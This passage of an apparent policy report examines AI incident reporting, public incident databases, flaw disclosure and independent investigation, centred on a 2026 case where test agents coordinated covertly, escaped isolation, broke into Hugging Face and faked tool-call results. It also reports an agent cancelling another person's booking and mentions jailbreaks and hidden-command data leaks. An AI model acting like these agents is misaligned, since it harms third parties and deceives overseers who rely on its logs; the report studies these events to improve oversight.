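Croxton and colleagues suggest that the proposed hub's staff might share incidents with CISA, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimize retribution against organizations that reported voluntarily. This is the proposal's weak point, because a company's lawyers would probably doubt that those steps would protect it. A hub at NIST would need a rule as firm as the one that keeps ASRS reporters' identities from the FAA, preferably in a statute.

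Both memos also invite whistleblowers to use the hub and call for legal protection against retaliation. A shared website could work, but whistleblower complaints and near-miss reports need different handling. An investigator may need to know who did what to pursue a complaint, while an analyst studying near misses should delete that information. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

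NIST's role has changed since 2024. It now receives voluntary reports under the *Key Practices*, and its guidance could become binding if California accepted it as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. Companies might then see NIST as less neutral, so the hub's staff should be separate from the people who write the guidance.

Congress has not created such a hub. Robusto pointed to two bills as signs of progress. The Secure AI Act would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents, and the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required a report on establishing one. The second passed a House committee in September 2024, but both lapsed when that Congress ended. An industry group has since proposed its own exchange, called SAFE. Accascina criticizes it because no public institution plays NASA's role.

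A trusted host would not be enough to make companies join. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railroads, modeled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and that some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. They expect AI developers to be hard to recruit too, because competition makes companies reluctant to share technical information. A government could require companies to join as a condition of its AI contracts, while leaving each employee free to decide whether to report.

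## Taking reports from users, affected parties and outside researchers

Many of the people an AI system harms have no connection to the company that built it, so an employee reporting scheme won't collect their reports. Holistic AI (2026), which sells AI governance software, described an Australian man who asked an agent to book a gym class and then to move him up the waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations, so it cancelled one and moved him up. The member who lost the place would have seen only a cancelled booking. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are discovered only if the people affected report them.

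Affected organizations sometimes notice an agent before its developer does. The Institute for Security and Technology's overview, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), names Hugging Face among those who reported the summer's incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at the company four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But affected parties miss things too, as the Philadelphia police did with the false murder tip.

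### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone, but each one needs a public source. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a submitter enters a document's web address, title, author, dates and full text. Editors then ask whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence, and whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. They prefer court filings and official reports, then independent journalism, and accept a social media post if it's the only direct evidence. The gym member would have to post publicly about the cancelled booking before submitting it.

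The guide calls each source document a report and the editors' summary of the event an incident. A second article or a later lawsuit about the same event becomes another report on the existing incident. Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. A robot that a worker unplugs in time qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. The attempt to copy a model's weights, which a network filter blocked, fits the database's short definition of an incident but might fail this stricter test.

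The AIAAIC Repository also relies on media reports and human editors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes its process in six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarize, approve and publish. Editors assess a submission's relevance, impact and credibility, and the volume of reports, then publish the results in an online spreadsheet.

The OECD's automated monitor, *AIM*, groups news articles about the same event and uses AI to write a summary, label the event an incident or a hazard, and explain the label.

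| Collection | Who finds the events | Who decides | Latest size found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The public and the editors | Editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | The public and contributors | Editors | Over 1,100 entries (July 2023) |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Software | About 17,600 incidents and hazards (September 2026) |

The OECD's total is more than 10 times the AIID's, but the two count different things. Of the 17 newest entries on the OECD monitor in mid-September, eight were hazards, and seven of those were warnings, forecasts or policy statements, including a speech by China's security minister. Two entries covered the same call by AI executives to slow development. Another copy of the OECD page from around the same date showed about 17,048 entries, so small changes in the total aren't evidence of a trend.

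### What the news leaves out

The AIID added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), 109 from February to April 2026 (May 2026 edition) and 148 from May to July 2026 (August 2026 edition). The last count is 36 percent higher than the one before it, but Atherton warns against reading clusters in the data as measures of how often harm occurs. He had searched Kosovo's media for older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. The batch also includes a June 2021 arrest in Maryland that reached the database about five years later.

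News coverage also favors visible harms. Scams and political manipulation account for 52 of the 148 incidents, while employment, pricing and profiling account for five. A fake video of a politician is meant to be seen, but a job applicant rejected by scoring software may never learn that it scored her, so she can't tell a journalist about it.

Other projects that reuse the data have the same gaps. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the AIID's reports, which makes them easier to analyze but can't add the missing ones. Funding also limits coverage. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the database had over 400,000 active users in 2025 but ran on a tight budget.

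Companies hold some of the missing information in the user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws that they already collect. McGregor (2026) calls these "incident analogues" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He thinks fear of lawsuits deters companies from cataloging them as harms.

### Matching new reports to known incidents

Finding duplicates by hand takes more work as a collection grows. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests matches for AIID editors. The software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares a new report with every known incident and ranks the closest.

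The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and kept 475 reports for testing. The best model put the correct incident in its top three 98.2 percent of the time using titles and descriptions, and 77.2 percent using titles alone, while a standard keyword method reached 58.4 percent. When the researchers added training reports in date order, accuracy fell as low as 88.3 percent before ending at 95.3 percent.

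The software is accurate enough to suggest matches to an editor. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the study doesn't show whether the software can recognize a new one. If it merged reports automatically, it could hide a new failure inside an old record. The researchers also hadn't tested it in the database's day-to-day operation.

### A public channel, step by step

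A channel for the general public should accept complaints from people who have no news article and don't know which model was involved. It could work like this:

1. Keep the form short. Ask what happened, when, whom it harmed, why the person suspects AI, and whether the danger continues. Let people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, and let them answer "don't know" when asked for the product.
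2. Accept evidence. People should be able to upload screenshots, emails, receipts and log extracts. Staff keep the originals unaltered and work from copies with unnecessary personal details removed.
3. Triage. A person reads any report of continuing danger the same day. Staff sort the rest by potential harm and strength of evidence.
4. Merge duplicates. Software suggests possible matches and an editor decides. The merged record keeps every report and shows how many independent people sent one.
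5. Route the report. The company receives the facts, without the reporter's name unless they agree. A regulator or the police also receive a copy if they have authority over the matter.
6. Give feedback. The reporter gets a reference number immediately, then hears what the company replied and how the case ended.

A gym member might write, "My booking disappeared, and the gym says I cancelled it." On its own, this report is weak evidence. If members of six gyms with the same booking software report the same thing, the people running the reporting channel have good reason to contact the software's maker.

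Step 5 is difficult in the US because no federal agency is responsible for AI complaints in general. McGregor writes that H.R. 9333, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and create a path to federal incident reporting. He advises governments to start with security incidents, since they already know how to collect that kind of data. Starting there would be easier politically, but it would exclude complaints like the rejected job applicant's.

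### What a flood of complaints can show

Vaccine safety shows how useful unverified reports can be. By July 1999, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The reports alone could not have produced that figure, because nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported or would have happened without the vaccine.

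Publicity can distort the number of complaints. After a widely reported fatal crash in August 2009, drivers sent NHTSA many more complaints about Toyotas accelerating on their own. NHTSA and NASA engineers later found no electronic fault that explained the dangerous cases, but they confirmed two mechanical hazards, floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck. Toyota had already recalled millions of cars for these problems. The complaints were about a real danger, but the increase didn't mean that the cars had suddenly become worse.

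Drug safety analysts partly get around the missing totals by comparing proportions. Suppose a public channel receives 2,000 reports about one company's agent, and 60 of them (3 percent) involve purchases that nobody approved. Among 20,000 reports about other agents, 100 (0.5 percent) do. The share is six times as high for the first company, so someone should investigate. But its agent doesn't necessarily make six times as many unapproved purchases, because a single news story about one could have prompted most of the 60 reports.

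### Researchers who look for flaws

An outside researcher may find a flaw before it harms anyone. In computer security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw (often 90 days), and then publish. This works less smoothly for AI. A security team may reject a report of discriminatory answers because it doesn't involve a break-in. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on several competitors' models, so the researcher may need to tell those companies too.

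Wei and Heim cite two proposals to address this. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued for extending coordinated disclosure to AI flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues called for a standard flaw report, company programs that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith testers, and a center that passes each report to every developer it may concern.

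Outside testers need protection because their work can violate a product's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice. A company can promise not to sue or ban testers if they use their own accounts, stop when they reach someone else's data, and report promptly. It can't make that promise for another firm whose systems a tester enters.

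Developers' reward programs in 2025 were fairly narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Google offered up to $30,000 for security flaws in its AI products, but excluded jailbreaks and told people to report them through the product's feedback button. These programs reward specialists for finding the flaws a company already worries about. They may not cover a researcher who notices an agent submitting real forms when it should be practicing.

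### Finding out whose agent it was

Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* lists attribution among the legal questions that the summer's incidents raised. A website's log typically records an internet address, a time and a request. It may not show whether a person or an agent sent the request, and the address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers.

Digital signatures can solve part of this problem:

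1. The company running the agent sends all its web traffic through one gateway.
2. The gateway adds the company's name, a random task number and a signature that only the company can produce.
3. The company publishes a key for checking its signatures, along with a contact address.
4. The website checks the signature and logs the task number.
5. If something goes wrong, the website's owner sends the task number to the contact, and the company looks up the agent's trajectory.

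The random number lets the company find the task without revealing the user's identity to the website. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025. If the false police tip had carried a signature, the police could have checked it to find out whose agent sent the tip.

However, traffic without a signature may still have come from an agent. People who run their own agents can leave the signature out, and an agent that escapes through a misconfigured network may bypass the gateway. Developers should therefore also answer questions from possible victims, such as whether any of the developer's agents contacted a certain server between 2 and 3 a.m. They can check their own network records and answer without revealing anything else.

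### What an affected party needs to know

Parnes advises companies to make sure AI developers can find them, and to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. A small organization can publish a security contact in security.txt, a standard file on its website. AI developers need a public contact too, since many victims have no contract with them.

Late notice can leave a victim with no evidence. Parnes notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. If they kept logs that long, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save the evidence when they heard about the false tip, and Services Australia would have had six when it learned of the Medicare breach. The companies that Google's Gemini breached would have lost their logs by the time Google confirmed the breaches.

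A useful notice would include:

- the agent's first and last contact, with the time zone
- the addresses and accounts it used
- what it read, copied or changed
- anything it left behind, such as files, new accounts or software packages
- what the developer has stopped, and which records it is preserving
- the name of someone who can answer questions

Parnes points out that the federal *Key Practices* tell developers to revoke only the credentials they control. The victim still has to cancel any access granted within its own systems and search for whatever the agent left there.

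### False reports and privacy

Any open channel will receive false reports. James Laidler, a doctor, once told VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff later contacted him and removed it with his permission. A company could do more damage by filing 200 plausible complaints about a competitor's product, and an AI model could write them in minutes.

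A reporting channel can handle ordinary false reports. If it received 1,000 reports a month and 300 were false or irrelevant, reading those 300 at 10 minutes each would take 50 hours, about a third of one person's monthly working hours. Deliberate floods of false reports are a bigger threat. The channel can limit submissions from one source and contact a sample of reporters. It should also not issue public warnings automatically when complaints reach a certain number. Anonymous reports should still count, but they need stronger evidence because nobody can ask the sender questions.

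It helps to separate the decision to accept a report from the decision to publish it. Staff can accept almost any report, then publish only what they have checked, along with the company's reply. The AIID's guide has sensible rules for publishing. Editors write "allegedly" where facts are disputed, usually leave out the names of private victims, and don't guess which company built an unidentified system.

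Privacy is harder to protect when a report contains intimate details. Someone reporting a chatbot's advice on self-harm may attach months of conversations, some of them about friends or family. The form should ask for only the relevant part, and staff should store contact details separately and delete them when the case closes. Even so, some people will not report. Dixon and Frase recommend combining reports from the public with voluntary and mandatory reporting by organizations, because each misses incidents on its own.

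## Investigating a serious failure

A report or an alert shows that something went wrong, but it rarely explains why. In aviation, investigators with legal powers look for the cause, following an international procedure and leaving decisions about liability to others. The outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face depended instead on the voluntary cooperation of OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine and agreed the questions with them.

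### How an air accident investigation works

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their central principle is that an investigation aims only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still decide blame and liability in separate proceedings.

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The lead investigator controls the wreckage and has unrestricted access to the recorders and air traffic control records. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative, with advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. They may examine the evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and comment on the draft.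 A preliminary report is due within 30 days and the final one within a year, if possible.

In the US, the NTSB works through these stages:

1. Secure the evidence. A team travels to the site and takes control of the wreckage and recorders. The NTSB can inspect premises and issue subpoenas for records and testimony.
2. Appoint parties. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can supply technical staff, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The FAA takes part by law. Lawyers and insurers may not.
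3. Establish the facts. Each group writes a factual report, which the NTSB publishes.
4. Analyze them. NTSB staff do this without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings.
5. Decide. The Board's members vote on the probable cause and any contributing factors.
6. Recommend. The NTSB can propose changes but can't order anyone to make them.

The party system gives the NTSB expertise that it could never keep on staff, because nobody understands an aircraft as well as the company that built it. It also allows companies that may soon face lawsuits to help collect the evidence, a conflict of interest that a RAND study of the NTSB warned about in the late 1990s. The NTSB's main defense is its power to withdraw a party's privileges. After Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation into the Alaska Airlines panel blowout in June 2024, the NTSB let it remain a party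 but cut off its access to the evidence investigators were gathering.

Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the Board's report as evidence, but lets them use the facts its investigators gathered. For example, a victim's family can show a jury what the flight data recorder captured, but not the Board's conclusion about the cause. Companies therefore have less to fear from a frank analysis, and victims keep most of their evidence.

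### Six steps for an AI failure

An AI investigator could adapt this procedure as follows:

1. Freeze the evidence. Stop the agent if it is still active, then copy the logs, model weights, test environment and network records before anyone cleans up.
2. Build a timeline. Put the records of the developer, the victim and any cloud provider on one clock, and mark the gaps.
3. Find similar agents. Search other runs of the same model for the behavior, including runs that ended harmlessly, and then check related models.
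4. Test causal explanations. Rerun the agent in a sealed copy of its environment, changing one factor at a time.
5. Check the findings. People read the raw records behind each important claim, and a model from another family repeats any analysis that an AI did.
6. Publish the facts, the methods and the remaining doubts, and describe anything withheld.

The harmless runs in step 3 serve as a comparison. If all 20 agents that broke into a server had received a certain instruction, but so had 10,000 agents that behaved well, the instruction can't have been enough on its own to cause the break-ins.

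In step 4, the result can depend on where the comparison starts. Suppose investigators suspect that agents attacked a server because they had an impossible task and could talk to other agents. The investigators run 500 agents in each of four conditions and count how many attack. The numbers are invented.

| | No contact with other agents | Contact with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | 0 | 10 |
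| Impossible task | 5 | 300 |

An investigator who adds either factor alone to an ordinary run gets only 5 or 10 attacks, and might dismiss both factors. Removing either factor from the conditions of the failure cuts the attacks from 300 to 10 or 5. The second comparison is more useful for choosing a repair because it shows that removing either factor would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

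### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. If reviewers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests, it may learn to refuse harmless ones too.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. A customer service agent may give generic advice because a limit on database requests stopped it from looking up an order.
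- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one was available.

The last group describes how an agent behaves, without implying that it thinks like a person. A single failure often has causes in several groups, and different people can fix them. For example, if a hidden command on a web page makes an agent send out private data, the developer can improve the filtering of the agent's inputs, and the company using the agent can block the page.

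The framework draws on approaches such as aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which also has levels for supervision and the organization as a whole. The AI version has no separate group for decisions by managers and staff, but the Hugging Face breach suggests it needs one.

### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they shared a server that supplied software packages.

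The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on the shared server. |
| May 26 | Agents have reached the internet by this date. Around the same time, an internal team notices notes and forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that they need not stop the test. |
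| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes the server, and responders find that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI replaces the server, adds protections and resumes testing. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
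| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds evidence of its agents' involvement. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but neither step had revealed who the attacker was.

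OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognized two of them as ones it had replaced after the attack. The two companies found the link by comparing records, which is a good reason to combine both sides' evidence early when building a timeline.

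### What the outside investigators could see

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research jointly published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

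The investigators couldn't run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company.

At first, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the team couldn't tell how many agents had seen the message board and stayed out of the attack. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts by searching for any agent that had used the main board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity and captured a bit over 90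 percent of the activity itself.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had to let AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. The model left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change and described the change as routine diagnostics, but the model's summary didn't make clear that this description was deceptive.

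Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, but they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A model from another company would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones, and it would have less reason to side with the agents under investigation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from reasoning traces to 30. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they weren't able to describe. They wrote that it had removed nothing of that kind except where the report noted it.

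They also acknowledged that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't need an invitation, so they don't face this pressure.

### What caused the breach

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

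The attack grew out of a mistaken belief about grading. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the specified flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such a flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the supposed grader, and some began searching Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

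This false belief was a cognitive error, but contextual factors made it matter. Many of the tasks were impossible by the intended route. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 percent. The figures may differ because a model can sometimes obtain a flag by an unintended route.)

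Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. This complicates the comparison, since an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working longer. Only an experiment that varies difficulty and budget separately could show how much each contributed.

The system factors came from training. In one exercise, an agent found a way to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found in its review that this kind of cheating and the probing of out-of-bounds systems both became more common during the training that led to the research model. OpenAI also thinks that practice with its official collaboration tool taught the model to work with other agents through unofficial channels.

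Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one declined to join. None tried to alert a person, and a search of the transcripts found at most six that had considered it.

OpenAI also tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Because the comparison changed both the software and the prompt, it can't show which of them lowered the rate. It also can't show whether either would have been enough once hundreds of other agents were urging a newcomer to join in.

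### Where the accounts differ

The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had likewise reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The evidence favors their view, but most agents apparently had both motives, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

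The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were mainly trying to get answers, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the temptation. If they were mainly trying to fool a grader, telling them accurately how grading works and removing the impossible tasks would help more.

The disagreement about the agents' tampering matters more to anyone who relies on logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the outside team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its set, in which an agent had successfully faked a tool call. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST".

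Both statements could be true if the log stored exactly what the tool returned, but the agent had falsified the result before it reached the log. The log would still mislead a reader. The fakes the team found were small, obvious tests, but the team acknowledged that more sophisticated ones would be harder to find. This is another reason to compare an agent's log with records from systems the agent doesn't control.

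OpenAI also wrote that the group of agents had completed its objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to get past the grader. The agents did gain extensive access to Hugging Face, including four private code repositories, so OpenAI may have been referring to that intrusion.

### What nobody outside OpenAI has established

The outside team doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. It also can't rule out that agents altered records later, because they had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board.

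The team's agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. OpenAI has answered the first question from its own records, but no outsider has checked the answer.

The biggest gap concerns OpenAI's own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that its incident-response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages. It's still unclear why the internal team's observation in May didn't reach those leaders, what the on-call staff knew on June 27, and who weighed the risks of resuming the tests on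 July 7.

The outside team did not examine these questions because OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were out of scope. The team's formal review period began on June 26, and nearly all the transcripts it read dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out this date limit. By contrast, the NTSB's report on TWA Flight 514 went back several years to warnings the FAA had not acted on.

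OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped it validate key findings. But CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep an expert's work confidential.

### The case for a standing board

GovAI wants independent investigations of serious events to be mandatory. It argues that the voluntary ones in 2026 produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

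Neither proposal requires a permanent body, since a government could appoint investigators for each case. A standing board, however, can act in the first hours, before anyone deletes evidence, and can compare failures across companies. Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, have favored an independent investigation agency as part of a wider reporting system. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted access like the NTSB's and full editorial independence, with a legal duty to submit to investigation after the most severe incidents.

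The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating investigation from liability. Engineers who decided to let a test continue can best explain why, but they have little reason to speak openly if a victim's lawyer can use their words. A board could protect their statements and its own analysis the way US law protects the NTSB's reports.

### The case against

The most practical objection is that expertise is scarce. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators who get access to confidential data may lack the skills to analyze it. Many people with those skills work for AI companies or depend on good relations with them, as METR acknowledges it does. A board could get help from the developer's engineers, as the NTSB does from Boeing's, but it would still need enough experts of its own to notice when those engineers were wrong. It would also need money for computing so that it didn't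 have to accept credits from the company under investigation.

Secrecy is easier to deal with, since investigators can study trade secrets on the developer's premises. OpenAI edited the outside team's report to protect its intellectual property, removing details of how it had trained the research model and how many agents it had run. If a board removed such details instead, readers would have to trust its judgment, but a board is better placed than the company to decide what the public needs to know.

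A board could issue early findings within 30 days, as Annex 13 already requires for air accidents, and take longer over questions about training and management. Waiting for a final report could be too slow, because Annex 13 allows a year for one and a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The Hugging Face investigators published about as quickly, four weeks after they reached an agreement with OpenAI.

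Overlap with regulators and courts is a more serious problem. After a breach like this one, the police, a regulator, the victim's lawyers and a board might all want the same servers and witnesses. Under US aviation law, the NTSB has priority over other federal agencies, but gives it up to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that someone may have caused the crash deliberately. An AI law would need an equivalent rule, which would be harder to write because an agent can carry out what looks like a crime without any person intending it.

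The legal basis of an investigation board also matters, as the closest US precedent shows. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacks. In a 2024 report, the board blamed a break-in at Microsoft on a series of avoidable errors by the company. But it couldn't issue subpoenas, and its members were officials and industry experts with other jobs. The board also existed only by executive decision, so the executive could end it the same way. In January 2025, the department dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese hacks of US telephone companies.

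The official steps of October 2026 are more modest. Neither the federal *Key Practices* nor Singapore's proposed pilot would give an investigator legal powers.

The objections are mostly reasons to keep a board small. It could have a permanent core of perhaps 20 investigators, call in outside specialists when needed, and take only a few cases a year. Congress would need to give it the power to preserve evidence, question staff and have the developer run the model under the board's supervision. The board should also choose its own cases and include near misses. In late June, OpenAI's agents had taken control of an internal server but had not yet broken into Hugging Face, and an investigation then might have prevented the attack.

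## Turning findings into fixes and shared lessons

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route that ran beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. In 2013, another military helicopter and regional jet had nearly collided in the same area, and a group of the airport's controllers had proposed moving the route, but the FAA had still not moved it by the time of the 2025 collision.

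### What people knew before the collision

The helicopter route left very little room for error, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit along the east bank of the river would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that 49 percent of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

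Several systems had recorded close encounters between aircraft near the airport.

| Source | What it contained | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data, January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters, 348 of them within 500 feet | The FAA had not used the data to track close encounters |
| FAA software that detects risky events | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA reviewers examined 874 of the software's reports and classified none as a near midair collision |
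| Collision-avoidance systems on airliners | About 15 instructions a month telling pilots to maneuver | The industry's data-sharing program, ASIAS, had the data but did not actively monitor it |
| Airline pilots' reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports describing close calls with helicopters | The airline and the FAA reviewed such reports but did not identify the collision risk |

Many of the encounters in the radar data may have been routine, because pilots can agree to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. But the FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it was hard to compare airports or tell whether the problem was getting worse.

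Nobody outside the FAA had all the relevant data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, couldn't see the radar data and often reviewed its own collision alerts months later. If a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggered an alert on an airliner, the helicopter's crew might never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such alerts.

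Some FAA staff were also afraid to speak. One safety specialist would not talk to NTSB investigators until she retired. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that witnesses faced retaliation even though she had made everyone at the agency's hearing promise not to retaliate, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. The controllers at the airport, however, said they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, and the FAA's program for controllers received 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023.

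The bigger problem was that speaking up didn't lead to changes. One controller recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB couldn't find any record of the proposals to move the route or of a reply. The controllers later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

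### Eleven unacceptable responses

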